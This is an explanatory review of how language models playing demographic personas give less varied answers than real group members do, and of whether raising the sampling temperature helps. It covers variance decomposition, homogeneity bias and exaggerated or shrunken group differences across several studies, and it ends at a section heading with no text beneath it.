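# Flattening of group differences in language model outputs, and whether sampling temperature can reduce it

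## What is group flattening, and what does the temperature setting change?

Group flattening is the loss of variety that usually occurs when a language model answers questions as a member of a demographic group. Its answers differ from one another much less than those of the group's real members do. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied 16 groups in the United States, among them Black women, Millennials and people with impaired vision. For each group, they collected answers from 100 people, and 100 answers from each of four language models told to speak as a member of the group. One question was what it is like to be such a person in American society today. They rated every answer on a five-point scale, which for that question measured how hard the answer makes life seem. The 100 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended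 to fall on only three of the five points, while the people's answers were almost always more varied.

The obvious remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Whether this helps depends on where the variety was lost and on which of two kinds of variation is meant, since people often call both "diversity".

### Simulated respondents

Simulated respondents are answers from a language model that researchers use in place of, or alongside, answers from people. The practice goes back to *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), published in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They wrote a short first-person backstory for each of thousands of participants in American surveys, based on that participant's answers about ideology, party, race, gender, age and so on. The language model GPT-3 then continued the text. For example, if the backstory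 ended with "In 2016, I voted for", GPT-3 would add a candidate's name.

GPT-3 gave a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 an average probability of 0.391, close to his 0.404 share among the survey's participants. Across three elections, the correlation between simulated and reported votes was 0.90 or higher for the whole sample. For pure independents, whose politics are hardest to infer from a backstory, it was only 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02. The method, which Argyle and colleagues named silicon sampling, was also cheap, with one of their three studies costing $29 in computing fees. By 2025 other papers had cited the work more than 1,300 times, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025).

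People now use simulated respondents to estimate opinion, to test products and questionnaires before people see them, and to label data, such as whether a message is offensive. Models answer cheaply and within minutes, even for populations that are expensive or difficult to interview. Wang and colleagues add that simulation can spare people distressing material. The New Statesman (2026) reported that in March 2026 the news site Axios cited a figure on public trust in doctors and nurses without at first disclosing that it came from AI-generated personas at the start-up Aaru. The polling company Gallup is comparing simulated answers, developed with the company Simile, with those of its own panel, and considers the early results for the general population close enough to continue. Pew Research Center has run similar experiments but does not use simulated answers in its reporting.

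All of this assumes, as Argyle and colleagues stated openly, that with enough samples the spread of simulated answers will match the spread of human ones. They did not expect a simulated answer to match the individual whose backstory they had used. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, describe researchers as treating the model like a respondent drawn at random from all the people who fit the description. Flattening is a failure of this assumption, which is still not safe to make with newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 still diverge meaningfully from human samples.

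### From a prompt to an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far, called the context, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the process. Argyle and colleagues illustrate the role of context with the words "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. Replacing "come" with "eat" makes "bananas" more likely than "home".

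A base model is a model trained only to predict text in this way. The GPT-3 that Argyle and colleagues used was a base model, so they wrote their prompts as unfinished text. Most familiar chat assistants are aligned models, which developers train further on human or AI preferences to make their answers more helpful and less harmful. This further training changes the scores, and it can change the opinions a model expresses as well as its manners. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites work by Rozado in which chat models leaned left on political tests while their base versions stayed comparatively neutral. The same training is also one of the main suspected causes of flattening.

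A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person. Wang and colleagues used the wording "Speak from the perspective of a Black woman living in America", changing the identity for each group. Other researchers write the description in the third person, or set up an interview in which the model plays the interviewee. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) used longer descriptions in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, supplying up to eight attributes of a real survey participant: gender, age, education, employment status, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity.

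Any persona prompt adds words to the context without changing the model itself. The added words shift the scores of the tokens that follow, but not necessarily towards the answers of real people. Taday Morocho and colleagues tested two small open models on more than 70,000 pairs of respondent and question, and found that the persona gave no clear overall gain in accuracy and in many cases lowered it.

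### The temperature formula

Temperature enters just before the random draw. Write z_i for the score of token i and T for the temperature. The probability of drawing token i is then

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The probability p_i is proportional to exp(z_i / T), and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a survey question has three possible answers, each a single token, and the model's scores for them are 2, 1 and 0.

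| Temperature | "Agree" (score 2) | "Neutral" (score 1) | "Disagree" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

At T = 1, the formula leaves the scores unchanged. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, which raises the probability of the most likely answer. A temperature above 1 narrows them, so probability shifts towards the less likely answers. "Agree" remains the most likely answer in every row.

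At very low temperatures, sampling is almost deterministic. Argyle and colleagues point out that at a temperature of 0.001, the model picks the more probable of two tokens practically every time, even if their probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. In one of their tests, GPT-3 predicted each participant's race from the participant's other answers, and at 0.001 it answered "white" for everyone. This is an example of modal collapse, in which nearly all sampled answers fall on a single option. At 0.7, it still answered "white" for 97 percent of participants, although only 80 percent were white.

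Czolgowski and Iyasele list temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0 in earlier survey simulations, with 0.7 the most common, and Taday Morocho and colleagues used 0.3. Any temperature below 1 makes the answers less varied than the model's own probabilities imply. With the scores in the table, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises the probability of "Agree" from 0.67 to 0.77. Some of the uniformity in published simulations therefore comes from the researchers' choice of temperature. That choice can't explain all of it, because Wang and colleagues found that their models flattened group differences even at a temperature of 1.

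A related setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, "Agree" and "Neutral" together reach 0.91, so "Disagree" would never appear.

The example is simpler than many real cases because a multiple-choice question may be answered by sampling a single token, so the token probabilities are also the probabilities of the opinions. A paragraph-long answer requires sampling a hundred tokens or more, and the temperature applies equally to all of them, including the many that affect only grammar or spelling.

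### Variety within a group, difference between groups

Within-group variety is how much answers differ among members of one group. Between-group difference is how far apart the typical answers of different groups are. Flattening means that within-group variety is lower in the model's answers than among people. Bringing the typical answers of two groups too close together is a separate error, shrinkage of between-group differences, and a model can make either error without the other.

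A standard identity in statistics ties the two quantities together. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean, and for any set of answers sorted into groups,

total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the group means,

where each group counts in proportion to its size. Take two groups of equal size and a scale from 1 to 5. In group A half the people answer 2 and half answer 4, so the mean is 3 and the variance is 1. In group B half answer 3 and half answer 5, which gives a mean of 4 and again a variance of 1. The average variance within the groups is 1. The two means, 3 and 4, each lie 0.5 from their midpoint, so their variance is 0.25, and the total is 1.25.

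Suppose a model always answers 3 when it plays a member of A and 4 when it plays a member of B. It gets each group's typical answer right, so the between-group part is still 0.25, but the within-group part drops from 1 to zero because simulated members of the same group never disagree. If the model instead always answers 2 for A and 5 for B, the within-group part is still zero, but the between-group part rises to 2.25. The total is then also 2.25, compared with 1.25 for people, so the total alone would make the model's answers look more varied than people's.

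Something close to this happens in practice. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. The personas included personal values as well as demographics, so "group" here means everyone who shares a profile. Among the people, the profile explained 0.192 of the variance in answers, which leaves about 0.81 for differences among people with the same profile. In units where the total human variance is 1, the persona explained 0.617 in the answers of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.468 in those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. These amounts were about 70 and 73 percent of each model's own variance, so the variance that the persona does not explain was very roughly 0.3 for Gemini and 0.2 for GPT-5-mini. Compared with people, the models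 exaggerated the differences between profiles and produced too little other variation.

Suchecki and Florès also repeated the same persona prompt to see how much the answers varied from run to run. This variation was only 12 percent of the variation among people that the profile doesn't explain. Run-to-run variation is what temperature directly changes.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found that three leading models compressed the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. Pew's experiments usually found exaggerated differences, but *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents also made some answers look nearly universal.

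Homogeneity bias is a model's tendency to make some groups more uniform than others. Detecting it means comparing the model's answers across groups, whereas detecting flattening means comparing them with real people's answers. Suppose men's and women's real answers are equally varied. A model that halved the variety in both groups would flatten them but show no homogeneity bias. A model that halved only the variety of women's answers would show both flattening and homogeneity bias.

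Repairing simulated respondents therefore requires finding out what the models flatten and whether a higher temperature restores it. The formula gives a reason for caution about raising the temperature, because it divides every score by the same number, whichever persona the prompt names, and contains no information about how the members of any group actually disagree. A higher temperature spreads out the answers within each group, but it also makes the groups more alike, because it moves them all towards the same even split among the options.

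## How much less varied are model answers than people's within the same group?

Wang and colleagues tested flattening directly, using free-text answers and 2023 models. Later studies, most of them using multiple-choice surveys, made similar comparisons with models released as late as mid-2026. They also found too little variety in model answers, although the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

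### The 2023 experiment

Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 16 groups are defined by race (Black, White and Asian people), gender (women, men and non-binary people), race and gender combined (Black women, Black men, White women and White men), age (Baby Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z) and disability (people with ADD or ADHD, people with impaired vision and people without disabilities). For each group, 100 members answered as themselves, and 100 outsiders wrote what they thought a member would answer. Wang and colleagues used the outsiders' answers in a separate test of whether models imitate outsiders' ideas of a group, so the human answers behind the flattening result come only from the 1,600 members.

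Every group answered the question about life in American society today and two questions about politics. For each axis, Wang and colleagues picked the political topics on which the groups differed most in a national election survey. The race groups also judged whether three social media messages were toxic, and the gender groups rewrote three gloomy messages to make them positive.

In July and August 2023, the researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and to two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. They sampled 100 answers to each question, usually asking for a paragraph of four or five sentences. When a model refused to answer, which happened less than 5 percent of the time, they asked again. They also deleted phrases that name the group, such as "as a woman", so that the labels would not affect the comparison.

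### Four measures of variety

Wang and colleagues used four measures of variety because a hundred paragraphs can differ in wording, subject or opinion, and no single number captures all of these differences.

The simplest measure is the share of rare word sequences, meaning the single words and pairs of neighbouring words in an answer that appear in fewer than 5 percent of the other 99 answers. It requires no judgement about meaning, but as a result, two people who make the same complaint in different words look varied, and spelling mistakes or nonsense raise the score.

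To compare meaning more closely, the researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction. The average distance between embeddings is the mean of this value over all 4,950 pairs among 100 answers.

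Embeddings also reflect topic and style, not only opinion. Two paragraphs for and against gun control may lie close together because both are about gun control. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) gives the example of two metaphors, one describing time as a river and the other as a thief. The ideas differ, but the texts share a language, a topic, a rough length and a chatty tone. Such shared features account for much of the similarity of about 0.7 that an earlier study had found between models' answers to the same prompt. Comparing models with people who answered the same questions partly solves this problem, but a model that always writes in the same polished register will still score as uniform even where its opinions vary.

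Another measure is the trace of the covariance matrix. It takes the variance of each number in the embedding across the 100 answers and adds these variances up, which gives the total spread around the average embedding. It cannot distinguish a hundred individual views from a hundred answers divided between two stock opinions that lie far apart. It also adds less independent evidence than it seems to. If all n embeddings have length 1, as many embedding programs ensure, and their average is m, then

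trace of covariance = average cosine distance = n / (n − 1) × (1 − |m|²),

so the two measures agree by construction.

The last measure counts how many of the five points on a rating scale the 100 answers use at least once. It is the easiest measure to interpret and ignores style, but it also ignores how many answers fall on each point. If 96 answers fall on one point and one on each of the other four, the count is five, the same as for an even split. People also rated their own answers, whereas GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers after seeing three examples. If GPT-3.5 avoided the ends of the scale, the models' answers would look less varied than they are, although this could not affect the measures based on words and embeddings.

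### What the experiment found

For nearly every group, model and measure, the models' answers were less varied than the people's. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied especially little and tended to fall into three of the five categories. Wizard Vicuna Uncensored's answers also varied little, although its developers had removed moralizing and other alignment-style answers from its training data. The measures have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more convincing than any one of them alone. For example, a uniform writing style could explain the embedding results but not the missing categories.

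In answers about being non-binary, the models often wrote about how hard it is when other people ignore one's pronouns, as if this were the same for everyone. The human answers were more complicated. One participant wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns." Another described misconceptions about who "qualifies" as non-binary. Mentioning a real and common problem in every answer can still misrepresent the group, because it leaves out members for whom the problem takes another form or doesn't arise.

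Some people may have used a language model to write their answers. One of the researchers read the answers from members of four groups and judged that between 0 and 7 of each 100 were probably written this way. Such answers would make the human answers look more uniform, so the true gap between people and models may be slightly larger than the measured one.

### Newer models

AI companies have replaced all four of these models several times since 2023, and more capable models could in principle give more varied answers. The later study with the most similar method is *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026), which examined racial personas. It asked 126 Americans six open questions, such as "Please describe your average day," and gave the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with persona prompts that matched the participants. Some prompts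 named only the person's race, and the fullest also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status.

Their diversity score, based on the average distance between embeddings, was 1.910 for people. For the models, it was 1.621 when the prompt named only race and 1.713 with the full profile. The paper does not explain the score's scale, so these values show which texts were more varied but not by what proportion. The extra details narrowed the gap a little, but most of it remained. Like Wang and colleagues, the researchers used a temperature of 1, so a low temperature cannot explain the gap.

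Surveys allow more exact comparisons because the answers are already numbers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reports the widest test, which started from 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about their work. The researchers had 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answer as 100 of these employees. Each persona prompt listed facts such as age, education, job role and sector, and included an instruction to use the full range of the answer scale.

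The models' answers varied less than people's. For the median model, the standard deviation of the answers to a question was 0.55 times the human value on questions about work performance, and 0.47 times on questions about work engagement, such as energy and dedication. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the median model's variance was about 30 and 22 percent of the human variance. The models chose the ends of the scale less often than people did, by 22 percentage points on average, and the midpoint more often, by 17 points. Newer releases did not steadily improve. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Claude Opus 4.7 on the study's overall score for similarity to people.

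These ratios describe the whole sample, so they don't directly show how much variety is lost within a group. A rough calculation indicates that most of the loss is among people with the same role. The largest reliable group difference among the employees was between managers and others, whose average scores were 0.46 standard deviations apart. Because a third of the sample were managers, that difference accounts for only about 5 percent of the variance in people's scores. A model that erased it completely but kept the variety within each role would still have 95 percent of the variance.

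In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap. They simulated 1,271 participants in the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey by giving GPT-4.1 each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026. The researchers registered its predictions before the survey went out, so it could not have seen the results in training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance was 0.06 for the simulated respondents and 0.10 for the 1,161 people who later answered. That is 60 percent of the human variance, about two to three times the share in the Lithuanian study. The much richer prompts may be one reason, but the studies also differ in their questions, models and populations.

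*Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when models can read interviews with survey respondents. The respondents were 19 employees of after-school programs who had talked with researchers for 15 to 25 minutes and filled in a 15-item questionnaire on why they exercise. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered the questionnaire with four kinds of prompt and at two temperatures. In all 24 combinations of model, prompt and temperature, the models' answers varied much less than the people's.

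Some of those combinations were almost certain to give that result, because the plainest prompt contained nothing about the individual. The model received the same text 19 times, and at a temperature of 0 its answers could barely vary. The results from prompts that included the interview are more informative. Those prompts raised the variance for Claude and GPT, but it stayed far below the human level. Nineteen people are too few for a precise estimate of the gap.

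When people tended to agree or disagree with a statement, the models in this study did so more strongly, whereas the models in the Lithuanian study gave answers nearer the middle of the scale. The simulated answers clustered together in both studies, so flattening can occur anywhere on a scale.

Other recent work also reports too little variety in model answers. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) compares several simulation methods on questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. For questions about economic competition and satisfaction with the political system, several methods predicted only a few of the available answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes too little variance as a consistent finding in the field.

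However, part of each gap in the survey figures probably comes from the temperature setting rather than the model, because the studies set temperatures below 1. Bafna and colleagues used 0.3, Zhang and colleagues used 0 and 0.5, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė requested 0.7 from the models that accept a setting.

### Do models flatten some groups more than others?

Research on human perception gives a reason to suspect that models flatten some groups more than others. People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, which psychologists call the out-group homogeneity effect. An engineer, for example, may think philosophers are more alike than engineers are.

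Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, looked for a similar pattern in ChatGPT. They had it write texts about Americans of different races and genders, and measured how similar the texts about each group were. Texts about racial minorities were more alike than texts about White Americans, and texts about women were slightly more alike than texts about men. The parallel with human perception is loose, because the human effect depends on which group the observer belongs to, and a language model belongs to none. ChatGPT instead portrayed groups with less social power as more uniform.

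This is homogeneity bias, and the measurement of it soon ran into a difficulty. Embeddings come from a language model too, one with possible biases of its own, so the program that compares the texts might create the apparent difference. Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4*, avoided embeddings by asking for completions of a single word or expression, which they could compare directly. They used 18 features of everyday situations as cues. Their measure, the probability of differentiation, is the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ:

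PD = 1 − Σ p_i²,

where p_i is the share of answers that give completion i. If half the answers are one word and half another, PD is 0.5, and if all are the same, it is 0. With this method the bias turned out to be brittle, meaning that changes in the set-up easily upset it. Of the tests of homogeneity bias described here, this comes closest to a failed replication. One-word completions are a narrow test, though, and leave little room for the repeated plots and themes that can make longer texts alike.

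Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, again used embeddings, this time with six newer models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. Each model wrote 30-word stories about Black men, Black women, White men and White women, based on 200 prompts. Stories about Black people were more alike than stories about White people in five of the six models, while Chocolatine-Fusion, a small open model, showed the reverse. Stories about women were more alike than stories about men in all but a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, which showed the reverse. In all three GPT models, stories about White men varied most, followed by those about Black men, White women and Black women.

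The direction of these differences is better established than their importance, because 200 stories form 19,900 pairs, enough to make even a very small difference in similarity statistically significant.

Lee and Jeon also tested whether stories about some groups are more alike because the model's next-word probabilities are more concentrated when it writes about, for example, a Black woman than a White man. They recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position in the stories and computed their entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. None of the six models showed a difference by gender. By race, only DeepSeek V3 and Chocolatine-Fusion showed a difference that was consistent across measures, and the two differences were in opposite directions. So in most of the models, the stories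 about some groups were more alike even though the entropy was similar. This is possible because a model can spread probability across many wordings of the same plot. The result also fits Lee's separate finding that the bias persisted when the temperature changed.

Persona prompts have a model speak as a member of a group, as simulated respondents do, rather than write about one. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compares self-descriptions from five models. Self-descriptions from non-binary personas were significantly less varied than others, while those from male personas were among the most varied. Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were less varied than personas of other races and ethnicities.

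Unequal variety in a model's output would not be an error if the groups really differed in this way. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues scored people's self-descriptions with the same method, which lets us check whether the groups differ. The table gives their diversity scores for prompts that named only the person's race, with higher values meaning more varied texts.

| Race | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
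| White | 1.917 | 1.684 |
| Black | 1.878 | 1.388 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.974 | 1.190 |
| Asian | 1.857 | 1.110 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.905 | 1.101 |

The human scores are nearly equal, and Hispanic participants have the highest. The models flattened every group, but White personas much less than the others. The same program did not make minority participants' own texts look unusually alike, which partly eases the worry about embeddings. The models' repeated vocabulary better explains the gap between personas. Words such as "heritage" and "resilience" were typical of the models' minority personas, while people of all races mostly wrote about work, family and everyday life. The human samples were small, with 21 to 28 people in each of these groups.

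However, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues cite 2025 work by Sethi and others that found no significant linguistic bias in AI-written persona descriptions, and quite diverse vocabulary. Studies that compare whole texts give fairly broad support for homogeneity bias by race. The evidence on women is weaker, and both results depend on the model and the task. Flattening is much more consistent, since it affected even the groups that the models portrayed with the most variety.

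### How much of the human spread is noise?

All these comparisons treat the variety of human answers as the target, but some people misread questions, click through a survey without thinking, or answer in a bad mood. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) notes that participants' answers often vary over time. If part of the human variation is error of this kind, a perfect simulation of what people think should vary less than their survey answers do.

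The objection is correct in principle, and test-retest reliability gives a rough idea of how much it matters. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė use a published value of 0.78 for people. On the usual interpretation, 78 percent of the variance in scores is stable and 22 percent is not. That value is for scores that combine many questions, where random errors partly cancel out, so answers to a single question are noisier.

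Noise could therefore explain much of the smaller gaps. In the Baltimore survey, the simulated respondents had 60 percent of the human variance. Noise would explain the whole shortfall if it made up 40 percent of the variance in people's answers and none of the variance in the model's. That much noise is plausible for single survey questions.

Random clicking cannot explain the larger gaps so easily. The Lithuanian questionnaire on work engagement has 17 items, and its internal consistency, which measures how closely the answers to different items go together, was 0.93 among the employees. By the standard formula, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44 between items. A random click on one item does not predict the answer to the next, so roughly 44 percent of the variance in a typical item must come from something more systematic. The median model produced only 22 percent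 of the human variance in total, which is half of that. The 44 percent figure is a rough estimate, because a careless person who ticks the same box all the way down also makes the items agree.

In Bafna and colleagues' study, the model's answers varied too little overall, and the model was also poor at predicting which questions people disagree on. Noise in people's answers is a poor explanation for the second problem. The researchers ranked their 22 questions by how much people's answers varied. When they split the human sample at random into two halves, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, so the ranking is stable. The correlation between the model's ranking and the human one was only 0.31. Carelessness that added the same amount of variance to every question would have left the human ranking unchanged.

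Wang and colleagues describe many of the human free-text answers as full of emotional and personal anecdotes. Variation in such answers can reflect real differences between people rather than measurement error, as when a non-binary person uses two sets of pronouns.

How much of the variation in people's answers a simulation should reproduce depends on its purpose. Predicting raw survey results, including how many people will pick an odd answer, requires both the stable differences between people and the random noise. A researcher who wants to know what the members of a group think needs only the stable differences. Their variance is smaller than the raw variance but, at least in the Lithuanian data, still well above what the models produced. Raising the temperature until the total variance matches is not enough for this purpose, because the variation it adds is random.

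## Do models erase the differences between groups or exaggerate them?

A model that gives too little variety within each group may place the groups either too close together or too far apart. Researchers have reported both errors. Sukiennik and others, whose work Czolgowski and Iyasele review, found that language models pull all cultures towards a moderate global average, which shrinks the differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) conclude the opposite, describing the simulated population as a caricature in which "who you are dictates what you think" far more than it does among real people.

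These findings conflict less than they seem to. They concern different kinds of groups and questions, and they rest on different measures.

### Explained variance

Chen and colleagues measure how strongly group membership predicts answers. Their measure is explained variance, the share of the total variance that lies between the groups. Statisticians write it as η² (eta squared):

η² = variance of the group means / total variance

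The value is 0 if all groups have the same mean, and 1 if the groups differ and everyone within a group gives the same answer.

Suppose two groups of equal size rate a policy from 0 to 100, and their means are 40 and 60. Each mean is 10 points from the overall mean of 50, so the variance of the group means is 100. If the variance within each group is 400, the total variance is 500, and group membership explains 100/500, or 20 percent, of it. The table compares these people with three imaginary models.

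| Answers from | Group means | Variance of group means | Variance within groups | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 and 60 | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Model with flattening only | 40 and 60 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Model with exaggerated differences only | 30 and 70 | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| Model with flattening and shrinkage | 45 and 55 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

All three models overstate how much of the variation group membership explains, but only one exaggerates the differences between groups. Explained variance is a ratio, so it rises when differences between groups grow or when variation within groups shrinks. Distinguishing these cases also requires measuring the size of the gap between groups.

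### A test with American and international surveys

Chen and colleagues took real people's profiles from two surveys. They used 10 questions and 14,704 participants from the General Social Survey, which covers attitudes in the United States, and 16 questions and 91,774 participants in 63 countries from the World Values Survey. The American profiles gave age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The international profiles gave country, age group, sex, education and whether the person lived in an urban or rural area.

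Four models then answered each question for about 100 of these people. One prompt showed the profile and told the model to "predict how this specific person would answer" by choosing one option. Another asked for the probability of each option. Each prompt ran twice at temperature 1.

The stereotyping index is the variance that group membership explains in a model's answers minus the variance it explains in people's answers. A positive value means that group membership predicts the model's answers better than it predicts people's. Chen and colleagues resampled the respondents 500 times and recalculated the index each time to find a 95 percent confidence interval. The table shows the median index for the single-answer prompt across pairs of one question and one grouping, such as confidence in banks and political views. The numbers in brackets show how many pairs had an interval that excluded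 zero.

| Model | American survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.048 (5 of 8) | +0.087 (30 of 32) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.081 (10 of 12) | +0.107 (31 of 32) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.026 (7 of 12) | +0.030 (22 of 32) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.051 (6 of 8) | +0.136 (31 of 32) |

Greater capability did not lower the index, which was higher for the larger Llama than for the smaller one, and higher for Sonnet than for the smaller Haiku. The medians are modest, but some single cases are extreme. On whether it is better for men to work and women to look after the home, political views explained about 10 percent of the variance in people's answers and 60 to 69 percent in the models'. On confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5 percent for people and up to 67 percent for models.

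Flattening alone could produce such ratios, but the gaps between groups were also larger in the simulated answers. Chen and colleagues compared the groups with the highest and lowest share of answers at the top end of the scale. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap was 2.3 times the human gap in the American survey and 2.5 times in the World Values Survey. One international question asked whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for people. The gap between education groups was less than 5 percentage points among real people and 74 points in the simulation.

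Sonnet also often got the order of the groups wrong. The group with the highest share differed from the one in the human data in 50 percent of the American comparisons and 72 percent of the international ones. A company that used these answers to choose which group to sell to would often pick the wrong one.

Sample size weakens part of this evidence. Chen and colleagues calculated people's explained variance from the full surveys, but the models' from only about 100 respondents per question. In small samples, group means differ by chance. Even if group membership has no effect, the expected explained variance is

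(k − 1) / (n − 1),

where k is the number of groups and n the number of respondents. With seven categories of political views and 100 respondents, this is 6 percent, which is similar to the median indices for the American survey. Running each prompt twice hardly helps, because the Claude models changed only 1 to 3 percent of their American answers between runs.

The problem could be much worse for countries. With 90 respondents from 40 countries, country would explain about 44 percent of the variance by chance alone, and resampling the same respondents would not remove this bias. Small samples inflate the gap between the highest and lowest groups for the same reason.

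Chance cannot explain values of 60 to 69 percent with seven political categories, but those values come from only two questions. The index requires ordered answers, which only three of the American questions had, and the third was about happiness. Chen and colleagues also used a measure that works for unordered answers, such as views on abortion and the death penalty. It showed the same tendency, although small samples raise it too.

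Suchecki and Florès provide stronger evidence than the median stereotyping index that models exaggerate differences between groups. They simulated 14,000 respondents and compared amounts of variance rather than shares of it.

### Exaggeration in free text

Wang and colleagues, whose main experiment showed flattening, also found exaggerated differences between identities. In a supplementary test, they compared the embedding distances between answers from different identities, such as Millennials and Baby Boomers, with the distances between answers from the same identity. They again left out the phrases that name the group. In all four models, the persona changed the answers, and the differences between identities were larger than among people, or even in answers by outsiders imitating a group.

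Part of the difference was in style. In some answers, GPT-4 used "Hey girl!" when it spoke as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when it spoke as a White man. Sometimes the assigned identity also dominated the content. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border, though few people with impaired vision would need to mention their eyesight to give an opinion on the subject.

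The embedding comparison used a t-test, which compares the difference between average distances with how much the distances vary. If the answers within each identity are very uniform, even a moderate difference between identities produces a large t-statistic. Flattening therefore affects both this test and explained variance, and neither can show by itself how much the models exaggerate differences between groups.

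### Country prompts that fall short

The evidence for shrinkage comes mainly from prompts that name a country. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) placed the answers of Google's Gemma 4 31B on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a chart of countries' values drawn from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. When the prompt asked for a typical human, the answers fell among those of Catholic European countries. Naming another country moved the answers towards that country's position, but they consistently stopped short of it.

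The simulated respondents from each country also had values much more similar to one another's than real people from that country do. This resembles the last row of the table of imaginary models, where flattening and shrinkage occur together. Country can then explain too much of the variance even though the countries are too close together. So a model can have a high stereotyping index for countries even if its answers stay near a Western default.

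Other studies found similar limits. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe work by Tao and others in which naming the country improved the match for 71 to 81 percent of countries with later GPT models but did not remove the Western default. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that country prompts move answers in the right direction, but that some cases remain difficult, depending on the model and country. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist even in Chinese models, and that matching a persona to a participant's nationality had a small but consistent effect.

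Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, measured how much closer country prompts bring models' answers to those of real people. They gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages, covering 13 countries. Compared with asking the question in English without naming a country, using a persona prompt reduced the distance to the real answers by about 16 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9 percent for GPT-5.4, and 6 percent for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B.

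The reductions were small even though the models responded to the country. On a scale from 0 to 1, the persona moved answers by about 0.2 on average but brought them only 0.02 to 0.06 closer to people's answers, because much of the movement was in the wrong direction or went too far. Answers improved most on religion, gender roles and work, where differences between countries are widely known. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

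These percentages understate the improvement because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single model answer with the full range of human answers. If half the people in a country choose one end of a scale and half choose the other, any single answer is 0.5 away from the human distribution. No persona could remove that part of the difference.

The wording of the prompt also matters. All four models moved further from their starting point when Wedgwood and colleagues asked how a person from the country would answer, instead of telling the model to answer as that person. The reduction in distance rose to about 20 percent for GPT-5.4 and Gemini and 11 percent for Qwen, but stayed at 6 percent for Claude. Chen and colleagues also asked for predictions, which may be one reason their simulated groups were so far apart.

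### Tasks where identity matters little

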